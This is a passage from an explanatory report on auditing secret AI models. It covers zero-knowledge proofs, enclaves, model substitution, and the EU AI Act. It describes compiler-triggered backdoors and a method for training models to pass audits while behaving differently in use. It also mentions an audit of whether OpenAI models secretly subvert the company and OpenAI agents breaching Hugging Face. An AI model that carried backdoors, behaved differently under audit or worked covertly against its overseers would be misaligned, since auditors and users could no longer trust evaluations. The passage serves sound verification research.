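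This is to be expected, given how often single tokens differ. According to Solberg, FlashProve's rounded model gives the highest probability to a different token than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. An honest owner who serves the ordinary compiled model would therefore usually be unable to prove that a reply is exactly right.

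Solberg's solution is to serve the rounded model itself, which makes the answers somewhat worse. For Qwen2.5-32B, rounding raises perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 8.3% over the 16-bit original, while a common 8-bit version raises it by 0.7%. Rounding lowered two newer models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by up to 1.7 percentage points. The rounded model generates text about as fast as the 8-bit version for a single user, but only 79% as fast for 32 users.

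Serving the model in integer arithmetic would make the compiled file easier to check. Integer sums are the same in any order, provided they don't overflow, so a compiler could rearrange them without changing the result. The compiler would have to keep every rounding step in place, which would rule out some ways of folding layers together. But the owner could then require identical outputs, the strictest degree of equivalence, and treat any difference in a test as an error.

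Song instead proposes checking the floating-point calculation that actually produced the answer. While the model runs, the system records its intermediate values. Afterwards it selects random pieces of the calculation and proves that each is correct to within normal rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random checks will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

By default, σ is 0.5, and Song uses 105 checks in each of three categories. A provider with half its work wrong would pass all 105 checks in a category with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of passing even once would be below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

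However, the default setting also lets a provider skip almost half the work without breaking the rules. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 checks in total and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. In one of Song's tests, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, using a weaker security setting. The proof that this version reveals nothing about the weights is unfinished.

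A check with a tolerance would probably miss the backdoors that honest compilers can activate through normal rounding differences. Song's system checks each piece using the inputs that piece actually received, so every piece could pass even though the final answer was altered. An exact proof would expose the altered answer, unless the rounded model had the same backdoor.

### Is the committed model the one in service?

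An owner could commit to a good model, prove its test score and then serve a cheaper one. The commitment prevents the owner from changing the model used in the proofs, but it doesn't control which model runs on the servers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to give customers, with every answer, a proof that the audited model produced it.

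Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as producing it, so few owners would prove every answer. Customers could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers after receiving them. If the owner had replaced 5% of the answers with ones the committed model would not have produced, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. Proving one answer in a hundred would add roughly 70% to 95% to the total computation. Sampling only works if the owner normally serves the rounded model, since otherwise honest answers would fail the checks too.

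A valid proof also doesn't show how much effort went into the model. An owner could advertise a huge architecture but commit to weights that are mostly zero, so that running the model takes almost no computation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines this kind of cheating. A test on data the auditor chooses should reveal that such a model performs badly.

When a model is inside a phone app, customers already have the compiled file, so they can measure its accuracy themselves without a proof. They would need the owner's help only to find out whether the file came from a particular committed model, or how the owner trained that model.

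### How a certified model can still fail

Even a correct proof about the right model can mislead if the owner knew the test in advance. Luck and colleagues show how a dishonest owner can pass an audit with a model that behaves very differently in use. They consider an insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy audit.

The insurer adds the audit cases to its training data with the correct answers. It then surrounds each one with almost identical cases marked "deny". For example, if an audit case is a valid claim for 4,000 dollars, the insurer might add claims for 3,999 and 4,001 dollars and mark both "deny". A model trained on this data approves the valid claims in the audit and denies nearly everything else. In one experiment, a model was more than 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind.

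Proving that the training was honest doesn't help, because the insurer did train the model on the data it committed to. Comparing the training data with the audit data may not help either. The insurer can add extra copies of the audit cases until common statistical tests find no difference.

A similar attack defeats fairness audits. The owner gives the audit cases random answers, so that two groups appear to be treated the same, and trains the model to decide all other cases by group membership. Luck and colleagues produced models that treated men and women almost the same in the audit and almost as differently as possible afterwards. Their main experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. Preliminary tests suggest versions of the attack also work on neural networks.

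Their last attack targets proofs of differential privacy and requires no knowledge of the audit. Differentially private training adds enough noise to hide the influence of any one record. If the owner puts ten copies of someone's record in the training data, that person can have about ten times the influence the noise was meant to hide, yet the owner can still prove that the training followed the rules.

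Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the weakness depends on using public test data, which the papers proposing the schemes allow. The cryptography in these schemes isn't broken, but their proofs show only that a model passed a particular test, while an auditor wants to know how it will perform on new cases.

The remedy for accuracy and fairness is to do things in the right order. The owner commits to the model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the owner proves the result on those. zkLLMPoT follows this order. Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases an accuracy audit needs. With n cases and a margin of δ, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

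2e^(−2nδ²).

For 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.07%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, the model passes with a measured rate of up to 7%, and the auditor can be confident that the true rate is at most 9%, because the margin applies twice. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

Audits are more expensive because each new model needs fresh test data. The owner may learn the test cases during an audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. Public benchmarks are unsuitable even for a first audit. Proving the answers also takes time. With FlashProve, proving 10,000 multiple-choice answers would take about 26 hours on one H100 if each question filled the 1,024-token limit. At zkLLMPoT's speed for a model with 13 billion weights, 10,000 texts of 512 tokens would take about 15 days if the owner proved them one at a time.

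The same remedy doesn't work for differential privacy, because the owner has to choose the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, and the owner could then prove that every record has a different signer. They have not worked out how to do this efficiently or shown that it would stop other kinds of manipulation.

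## Letting auditors test a secret model inside protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show an auditor how a secret model scored, but it takes far more computation than running the model, often by several orders of magnitude, and the owner has to see the test questions. An enclave can avoid both problems. The owner sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the tests, and the enclave releases only the results both agreed to release, with an attestation of what ran. But both sides have to trust the hardware, which is most vulnerable to someone with physical access.

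Auditors keep their questions secret because a model's owner who sees them may train the model on them, even by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Testing a model through the owner's ordinary online service reveals the questions to the owner. An auditor with a copy of the weights could test in private, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's readable weights for this purpose.

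### From the audit to the customer's answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that links a model's test score to the answers customers later get. Hugenroth also worked on Attestable Builds, and this system likewise uses a public starting image, a sandbox and a transparency log. The first step is optional:

1. The owner sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which quantizes it and returns the result encrypted. The enclave publishes an attestation containing the hashes of both versions.
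2. The auditor agrees on the test code and data with a regulator, then sends them encrypted to a fresh enclave. The owner sends the model. The enclave runs the tests, publishes the score with an attestation containing the hashes of the model and the tests, and shuts down.
3. Another enclave serves customers. It downloads the earlier attestations, hashes the model that the owner loads and stops if the hash is wrong. Each answer comes with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

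A customer can check that an answer came from the audited model and that this model got the published score. The tests stay secret, so the customer can't judge whether the score is meaningful and has to trust the auditor and the regulator. A customer who gets a harmful answer can show the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it.

The pseudocode for the second step leaves the score out of the data that the hardware signs, although the text says the attestation covers it. A real system would have to include the score in the signed data, since otherwise someone could attach a false score to a genuine attestation.

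The first step, quantizing the model, is a small compile job. Schnabl and colleagues use it so that an owner can audit the quantized model as an approximation of the original, which is the model they serve. But the attestation proves only where the quantized model came from. The two models may behave differently, which a dishonest owner could exploit. It would be safer to run the whole compiler in the first enclave, then audit and serve the same compiled file.

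The prototype ran a 4-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model with 8 billion weights, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them attempts to provoke toxic replies). The graphics processor used for comparison ran the model at 16 bits.

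| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest came from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected a protected graphics processor to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's later measurements, which showed an average loss of about 4%, suggest the overhead could be much lower for tests that only use the model's answers.

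### Inspecting a model changes how it runs

An auditor can't settle every question about a model from its answers alone. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* gives as examples suppressed capabilities and dangerous knowledge that the owner has not fully removed. To look for these, an auditor may need the model's internal activations, the arrays of numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need this kind of access.

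In 2026 Tlaie tried this kind of audit for Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, using an enclave on Tinfoil's platform. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, so they have an interest in its success. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Its weights are public (Fixstars, 2026), so the trial put no secret at risk. The inspection tool was *vLLM-lens*, open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute that can read a model's activations and change them to steer its behaviour.

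Inspecting the model took 33% to 38% longer in protected mode than outside it, while protected mode usually adds only 5% to 7% on these chips. The difference arises because the inspection tool has to turn off a feature that speeds up serving. Each token takes hundreds of operations, and an ordinary processor normally has to send the graphics processor a command for each one. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, avoids this by recording the whole sequence once and then replaying it with a single command per token. The inspection tool copies activations using small pieces of Python code that run as each layer runs, and a replay skips that code.

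Each of those commands is an exchange between the two processors, and these exchanges cause most of the slowdown in protected mode. At the 41 microseconds per exchange measured on the B300, three hundred exchanges would add about 12 milliseconds to each token, compared with 0.04 milliseconds for a single exchange.

| Set-up | Unprotected | Protected | Added by protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
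| Recording on, stock software | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, stock software | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with the inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These times appear to be for another model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. For GLM-5.1, they give only two overhead percentages, 6.7% with recording on and 33.4% with the inspection tool. In both cases, most of the extra overhead comes from turning recording off, and the tool itself adds little.

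The percentages don't include a larger slowdown. Turning recording off made the model take 3.6 times as long even without protection, and an inspected model in an enclave took almost five times as long as an ordinary one outside. An auditor can tolerate this, since *vLLM-Lens* lists less than six minutes for a full evaluation of GLM-5, a model of about the same size, on five machines. But no owner would want to serve customers so slowly, so the auditor inspects a model that runs differently from the one customers use.

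A replay starts the same operations in the same order, so turning recording off shouldn't by itself change the answers. But in recent versions of vLLM, the usual setting for turning it off also disables PyTorch's compiler, and some of the backdoors that Chen and colleagues created work only after that compiler has processed the model. An auditor could therefore find nothing wrong with the uncompiled version while customers used a compiled version with an active backdoor.

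When the compiler fuses operations, it can also remove intermediate results that the auditor wants to see. In the toy model, the fused operation never writes the convolution's output to memory, so a tool can't copy it from there. Other tools have the same trouble with optimized execution. For example, the command that vLLM (2026) gives for a monitoring tool called Glassbox also turns recording off.

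McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers under inspection. That would recover much of the speed, but those layers would still run differently. A more complete solution is to make the copying an operation on the graphics processor, so that vLLM records it with everything else. Software that does this already exists for ordinary servers.

For a compiled model, the owner would have to tell the compiler in advance which arrays to keep. The owner could then use the same compiled file to serve customers with the copying switched off, and the auditor could switch it on. Keeping an array prevents some fusion, but the loss should be small if the auditor needs only the arrays between layers. *vLLM-Lens* works only with these arrays, which hold the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

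A check that needs less computation is to load both versions into the enclave, run the auditor's prompts through each and report how often the answers differ. This would catch ordinary compiler errors, but it would miss a backdoor unless a prompt contained the trigger.

The audited and deployed copies may run with different settings even if they use the same model file. According to the enclave company Phala, one of vLLM's default scheduling methods normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step but adds about 4 in protected mode. An owner who serves customers outside an enclave therefore has an innocent reason to configure the audited copy differently.

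Customers would still need evidence that they are getting the audited version. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The third step of Attestable Audits provides this evidence, but only if the owner serves customers from an enclave.

### What the results can leak

Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an enclave doesn't stop its own software from leaking secrets. What an auditor can learn about the model therefore depends on what the test code is allowed to release.

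A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most

log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits.

A score computed honestly reveals almost nothing about the weights, but malicious test code could use the score's 9 bits to leak part of the model. At that rate, leaking a 10-kilobyte description of the architecture would take about 9,000 audits. If the enclave also released a pass or fail for each question, each audit could leak 500 bits, and 160 audits would be enough. The owner can limit leakage by restricting both the number of audits and the detail in each result.

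In Attestable Audits, the test code is supposed to produce a single combined result, but the published protocol doesn't limit the result's length. Malicious code could therefore output the model's weights as its result, and the enclave would publish them in the log. To prevent this, the enclave's public starting image should reject any result that isn't in an agreed format. If it accepts only whole percentages, each audit can leak fewer than 7 bits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar restriction for checking what an AI developer's computers have been doing. Its evaluation environment would release only a disclosure in a format agreed in advance.

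Activations are far more revealing than scores. The unit in the zero-knowledge example had secret weights of 5 and −3. An auditor who sees that inputs of 7 and 2 give 29, before any rounding, and that inputs of 1 and 1 give 2, can write

7w₁ + 2w₂ = 29 and w₁ + w₂ = 2,

and the only solution is w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −3. For a layer with 6,000 inputs, the auditor would need 6,000 sufficiently different input arrays and the matching outputs. Each token supplies one array, so a long document might be enough. Copying only the residual stream makes this harder, because the auditor then sees the combined effect of several operations.

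Analyzing the activations inside the enclave is safer. For example, an auditor could train a small classifier there to recognize when the model is lying, and take out only the classifier's accuracy. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for running such analyses without exposing the weights, with controls on how much information leaves the enclave. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is still a design that needs to be built and tested.

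The auditor may also learn about the architecture while writing the inspection code, because the code must use the names of the layers and the sizes of the arrays. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the total size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive.

### Approving each other's code

In Attestable Audits, the regulator approves the test code, which the model's owner doesn't see. Google DeepMind announced a pilot in August 2026 that required approval from both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The pilot ran a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a protected H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested the model with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own secret prompts. A forerunner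 in 2024 had used only public material: GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set.

The pilot ran on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The model's owner can first supply a mock model, so that the auditor can write tests without seeing the real one. Each side then uploads its code and secret files, and the enclave runs the code only after both have approved it. Both sides also decide who gets the results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the auditors could not see the weights.

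Either side may hide parts of its code. PySyft's companion software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. But hidden test code could use permitted arithmetic to secretly encode information about the model's weights in the score. The check also doesn't show that hidden code calculates the score fairly.

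Google's own code did not fully meet this standard. Rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so some of it was neither inspected nor included on the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestations, so the auditors relied partly on Google to keep their prompts secret from Google. The pilot shows that a large developer will submit a commercial model to this kind of test, but it is weaker evidence that the prompts were safe.

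AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the replies, so more than a score left the enclave. This probably did Google little harm, since anyone can collect replies from a public model. Trask and colleagues don't report the grades or describe any check that customers get the version AVERI tested.

They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing overhead. *Auditor in a box* proposes giving some of this work to an AI model inside the enclave, which would act as an intermediary under a plan that both sides have signed and neither could change alone. The model's weights would be public, so both sides could test an identical copy beforehand, but either could also use that copy to search for inputs that fool the intermediary.

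## Whether secrecy and auditability conflict

Google DeepMind's pilot let outsiders test a commercial model without seeing its weights, but they could only send it prompts and grade the replies. Many auditors want to look inside the model, and many owners fear that anyone who does will leave with the secret. The supposed conflict rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Queries alone can't establish some of the properties an auditor cares about.
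2. To establish those properties, the auditor needs access to the model's internals.
3. Anyone with that access learns the owner's secret.
4. An owner who keeps the secret therefore has to accept a weaker audit.

### What queries can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights and activations, calculate gradients and retrain the model. When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits of the leading private models had mostly been black-box.

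Their main point is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can easily miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model will never behave in a particular way.

Gradients make the search much faster. Each of the toy model's pictures consists of 3,072 numbers. An auditor who can only query the model would change these numbers one at a time to find out how each affects the score for a wrong answer, which takes 3,072 extra queries. Someone with the weights gets the same information from a single gradient calculation, which takes about as long as a few runs of the model. An attack that repeats this step 100 times would take about 300,000 queries without gradients.

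Retraining can reveal abilities that the owner tried to remove. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals. An auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or suppressed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the model. Queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk for the owner than deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice. The trial on GLM-5.1 supports the last point, since the inspected model ran differently from the one customers would use. But queries won't show how the system behaves in practice if the owner recognizes the auditor's queries and sends them to a better model.

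The two papers are compatible, because one argues that queries are necessary and the other that they are not enough. Whether queries are enough depends on the property being audited. Random tests can measure an error rate, but they can't rule out a hidden trigger.

White-box methods don't fully solve that problem either. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. The auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't pandering. This is better evidence than a set of even-handed replies, but a better classifier might still succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

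### What the weights cannot tell an auditor

The information that queries miss is often in the owner's records, not inside the model as the second premise assumes. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the owner's tests.

An audit that began in November 2026 shows how much can depend on such records. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

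- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A copy of the finished weights would help an auditor check the second claim and part of the fourth. It would not be enough to check the first, which depends mainly on what happened in training, or the third, which depends mainly on logs of what the models did in use.

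Employees are another source of information. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. Researchers may learn of a serious problem this way without learning anything about the architecture.

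So the premise is true only for some properties, such as suppressed knowledge. An auditor should say which property they want to check before asking for the weights, and refusing to share the weights doesn't justify an owner in withholding everything else.

### Does access give the secret away?

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The story, which The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One of Reuters' sources said the information companies most want to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

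Outside attackers also target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a thief would have much more to gain if METR's computers held a leading company's model weights.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish disclosure. AI companies also trust their own employees with these secrets while trying to hire each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater risk than auditors. But employees can lose their jobs for leaking secrets, and it's unclear whether a contract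 alone would deter an auditor as much.

Contracts and guarded rooms protect a model's weights better than they protect its architecture. Nobody can memorize 400 billion weights, but an engineer could remember a new kind of layer after seeing it once, and might use the idea years later without meaning to.

Anthropic's rules for METR reflect this difference. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the few exceptions, which include model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really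 matter to an assessment.

The strongest reply to the third premise is that an auditor can run programs on the weights without receiving them, for instance in an enclave. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of audit techniques, it allows gradient attacks, retraining and everything else that full white-box access allows, except copying the weights.

The results can still leak the weights, as activations can. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for owners to object to particular requests and have the disputes adjudicated. The adjudicator would need to understand both the audit and how its results could leak the weights.

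Controlled access works best when the auditor can write down the question beforehand and the answer is short, such as the share of a set of prompts that activates a particular pattern. In exploratory work, researchers use each result to decide what to look at next, so they may need to see many results. A researcher who examines 10,000 plots of one kilobyte each has received ten megabytes, a thousand times the size of a 10-kilobyte description of an architecture. Limiting the researcher to a few agreed numbers would make most of this work impossible. Letting the researcher explore inside the enclave through an AI assistant might help, but then someone has to trust the assistant's judgment.

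Secrecy and auditability therefore do not always conflict. Owners can keep their weights secret and still allow many kinds of deep tests. Secrecy still conflicts with open-ended investigation, and the conflict is worse when the architecture is also secret.

### What a proof leaves for people to decide

Even if the cryptography and hardware worked perfectly and cost nothing, an auditor would still have to decide what to ask the owner to prove. For example, ZkAudit lets an owner prove the result of a search for copyrighted pictures in secret training data, but only if someone thinks to ask for that search.

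The test also has to be good. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. The claim is only as sound as those tests. If an auditor tests for dangerous medical advice using only questions worded as a doctor would ask them, a proof of a perfect score would be valid but wouldn't show how the model answers a frightened patient.

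Some of the most important findings are about problems nobody had thought to test for. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. They could examine it because the data was open. OpenAI similarly says of its new program of outside assessments that access to internal resources can help assessors uncover failures the company may not have anticipated (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

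Finding such problems also takes time. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missed key details. A proof that the logs were complete would have helped the researchers trust the material, but it would not have helped them read it.

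### From the audited weights to the answer on the screen

Even a good audit helps a customer only if it covers the model that produced the customer's answer. The owner audits some weights, compiles them into a file, deploys a file and sends out answers. An outsider relying on the audit needs evidence for each step.

| Link | Evidence that could secure it | Who supplies it as of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
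| Audit result to audited weights | A commitment to the weights, and an attestation or proof of the test | Pilots and prototypes |
| Audited weights to compiled file | An attestation or proof of the compilation, plus a check of equivalence | Prototypes for ordinary software, but apparently no service for secret models |
| Compiled file to file in service | An attestation from the enclave that serves customers | Specialist enclave hosts, but apparently none of the largest AI vendors |
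| File in service to answer received | A signed attestation or zero-knowledge proof for each answer | Research prototypes |

Each piece of evidence in the chain has to refer to something that the next piece also refers to. If the auditor's report contains a hash of the original weights and the server's attestation contains a hash of the compiled file, a customer can't connect them without a certificate that contains both hashes. Attestable Builds describes how to produce that kind of certificate for ordinary programs.

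Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, make the same point about proofs. They divide a model's life into six stages, from collecting data to removing it from the trained model, and require a proof at each stage that its input was the previous stage's output. They knew of no system that covered the whole sequence. Compilation isn't one of the stages. The sequence goes straight from evaluating a model to serving it, so a verifier could check every stage and still not know what the compiler did in between.

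The most systematic survey of what vendors offer is by Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, who reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. The survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model in use. Fifteen of them had some commercial basis, such as counting tokens, filtering outputs or limiting how fast a customer can send requests. The methods that would secure the chain were mostly among the other five:

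- Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but neither attached an attestation to the answers from its hosted AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no enclave service for their models.
- None of the four offered zero-knowledge proofs of answers.
- None offered a certificate linking each answer to its input, the weights and the enclave that ran them.
- Vendors offered tools for testing models, but none of them cryptographically signed the results.

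Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning, which lets them recognize it when a customer sends it back. An outsider can't use the signature to determine which weights produced the reasoning, because a provider that had secretly switched models could sign the new model's reasoning just as easily.

In the September 2026 survey, Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of answers were roughly five to ten years away. Anthropic released FlashProve less than eight weeks later, so the estimate now looks pessimistic, although not yet wrong. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the published code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that zero-knowledge proofs of answers could also help verify compliance with limits on the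 pace of AI development.

Ansari also considered who might try to cheat. Many of the 20 methods work well against an ordinary customer who misuses a model, because vendors designed them for that purpose, but they work much less well against the company that runs the model. Ansari judged 17 of them inadequate against an operator with a state's resources, and the other three only partly effective. These ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven methods and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

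### When the customer gets a compressed model

A likely way for the deployed model to differ from the audited one is for a provider to have the model audited at full precision and then serve a compressed version. Quantizing a model with 70 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces the memory it needs from 140 GB to 35 GB. The provider may not mean to deceive anyone, since quantization is a normal part of compilation, but the published score is for a model that customers never use.

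A commitment to the original weights doesn't show whether the model was compressed carefully, because the file's hash changes either way. A proof for each answer doesn't show that the audited model produced it if the proof refers to a commitment to a different model. According to Infobae, Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick published by a third party. If an auditor had tested Meta's original instead, every customer could receive a valid proof for a model the auditor had never examined.

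Auditing the compiled file itself would prevent this. If the provider later compresses the model further, the new file would need its own audit, or at least a certificate for the new compilation and a repeat of the most important tests.

Without the provider's help, customers have to look for statistical differences in the model's answers. Suppose the full model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the compressed one with 3%. Someone who knows the 2% figure would need about 2,000 requests to have a 90% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The provider might also notice 2,000 harmful requests from one account.

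*Model Equality Testing* (2025) describes a more general test, which compares a sample of a service's replies with a sample from the published weights. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 produced text measurably different from that produced by Meta's own weights. The differences could come from quantization, software bugs, or deliberate changes such as watermarks, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

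*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined how a dishonest provider could evade tests for model substitution. Methods that use only the output text had trouble detecting quantized models, and a provider could also hide a substitution by making it for only some requests. Token probabilities provide much more information, but many services don't disclose them.

It's much easier to detect a substitution by repeating the calculation. The checker runs the audited model on the text the customer received and counts the positions where the model would have chosen a different token. Suppose normal rounding changes 0.5% of choices and compression changes 6.8%, the lower of Solberg's two figures for FlashProve's rounded model. In a 300-token reply, an honest service would produce one or two differences on average, and the compressed model about 20. *DiFR* (2025) develops this approach for replies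 that involve random choices by using the same random numbers in both runs. This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

A secret model is hard to check because the checker needs the audited weights. An auditor could keep the weights in an enclave, accept replies from customers and return only the number of differences from the audited model's output. That would reveal little about the model, and the provider could not easily recognize a test, because customers could submit replies they had already received in ordinary use. The provider would have to disclose its random choices, and the auditor would have to keep the old model available for as long as customers might want to check.

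FlashProve does not need a separate copy. Replaying a sample of replies takes far less computation than proving them, but gives statistical evidence instead of a cryptographic guarantee. Statistical evidence may well be enough for ordinary commercial disputes about compression.

### What the law lets auditors see

The EU's AI Act gives regulators, but not the public, access to secret models. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, including the architecture and the number of weights, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate such models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

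Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, an authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and if tests and documentation have proved insufficient. These systems were due to comply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

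The Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Under the Act, therefore, secrecy is not a reason to refuse an audit. A legal duty of confidentiality protects the owner's secrets, whereas an enclave would protect them with hardware. While the Act was still a draft, Google lobbied against access to source code, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

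The law covers a model's training better than its deployment. Ansari points out that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that the threshold doesn't count the computation used to run the model. A regulator can ask for documents about the weights, but a customer has no routine way to check which version of the model produced an answer.

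Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require regular independent audits of the largest AI developers. The audits will be annual, starting in 2028. How much they can establish will depend on the access auditors get, and so far most experience with deep access comes from voluntary agreements.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The public has to trust the evaluator, whereas anyone could check a zero-knowledge proof. But an evaluator can look into questions that nobody knows how to express as a proof.

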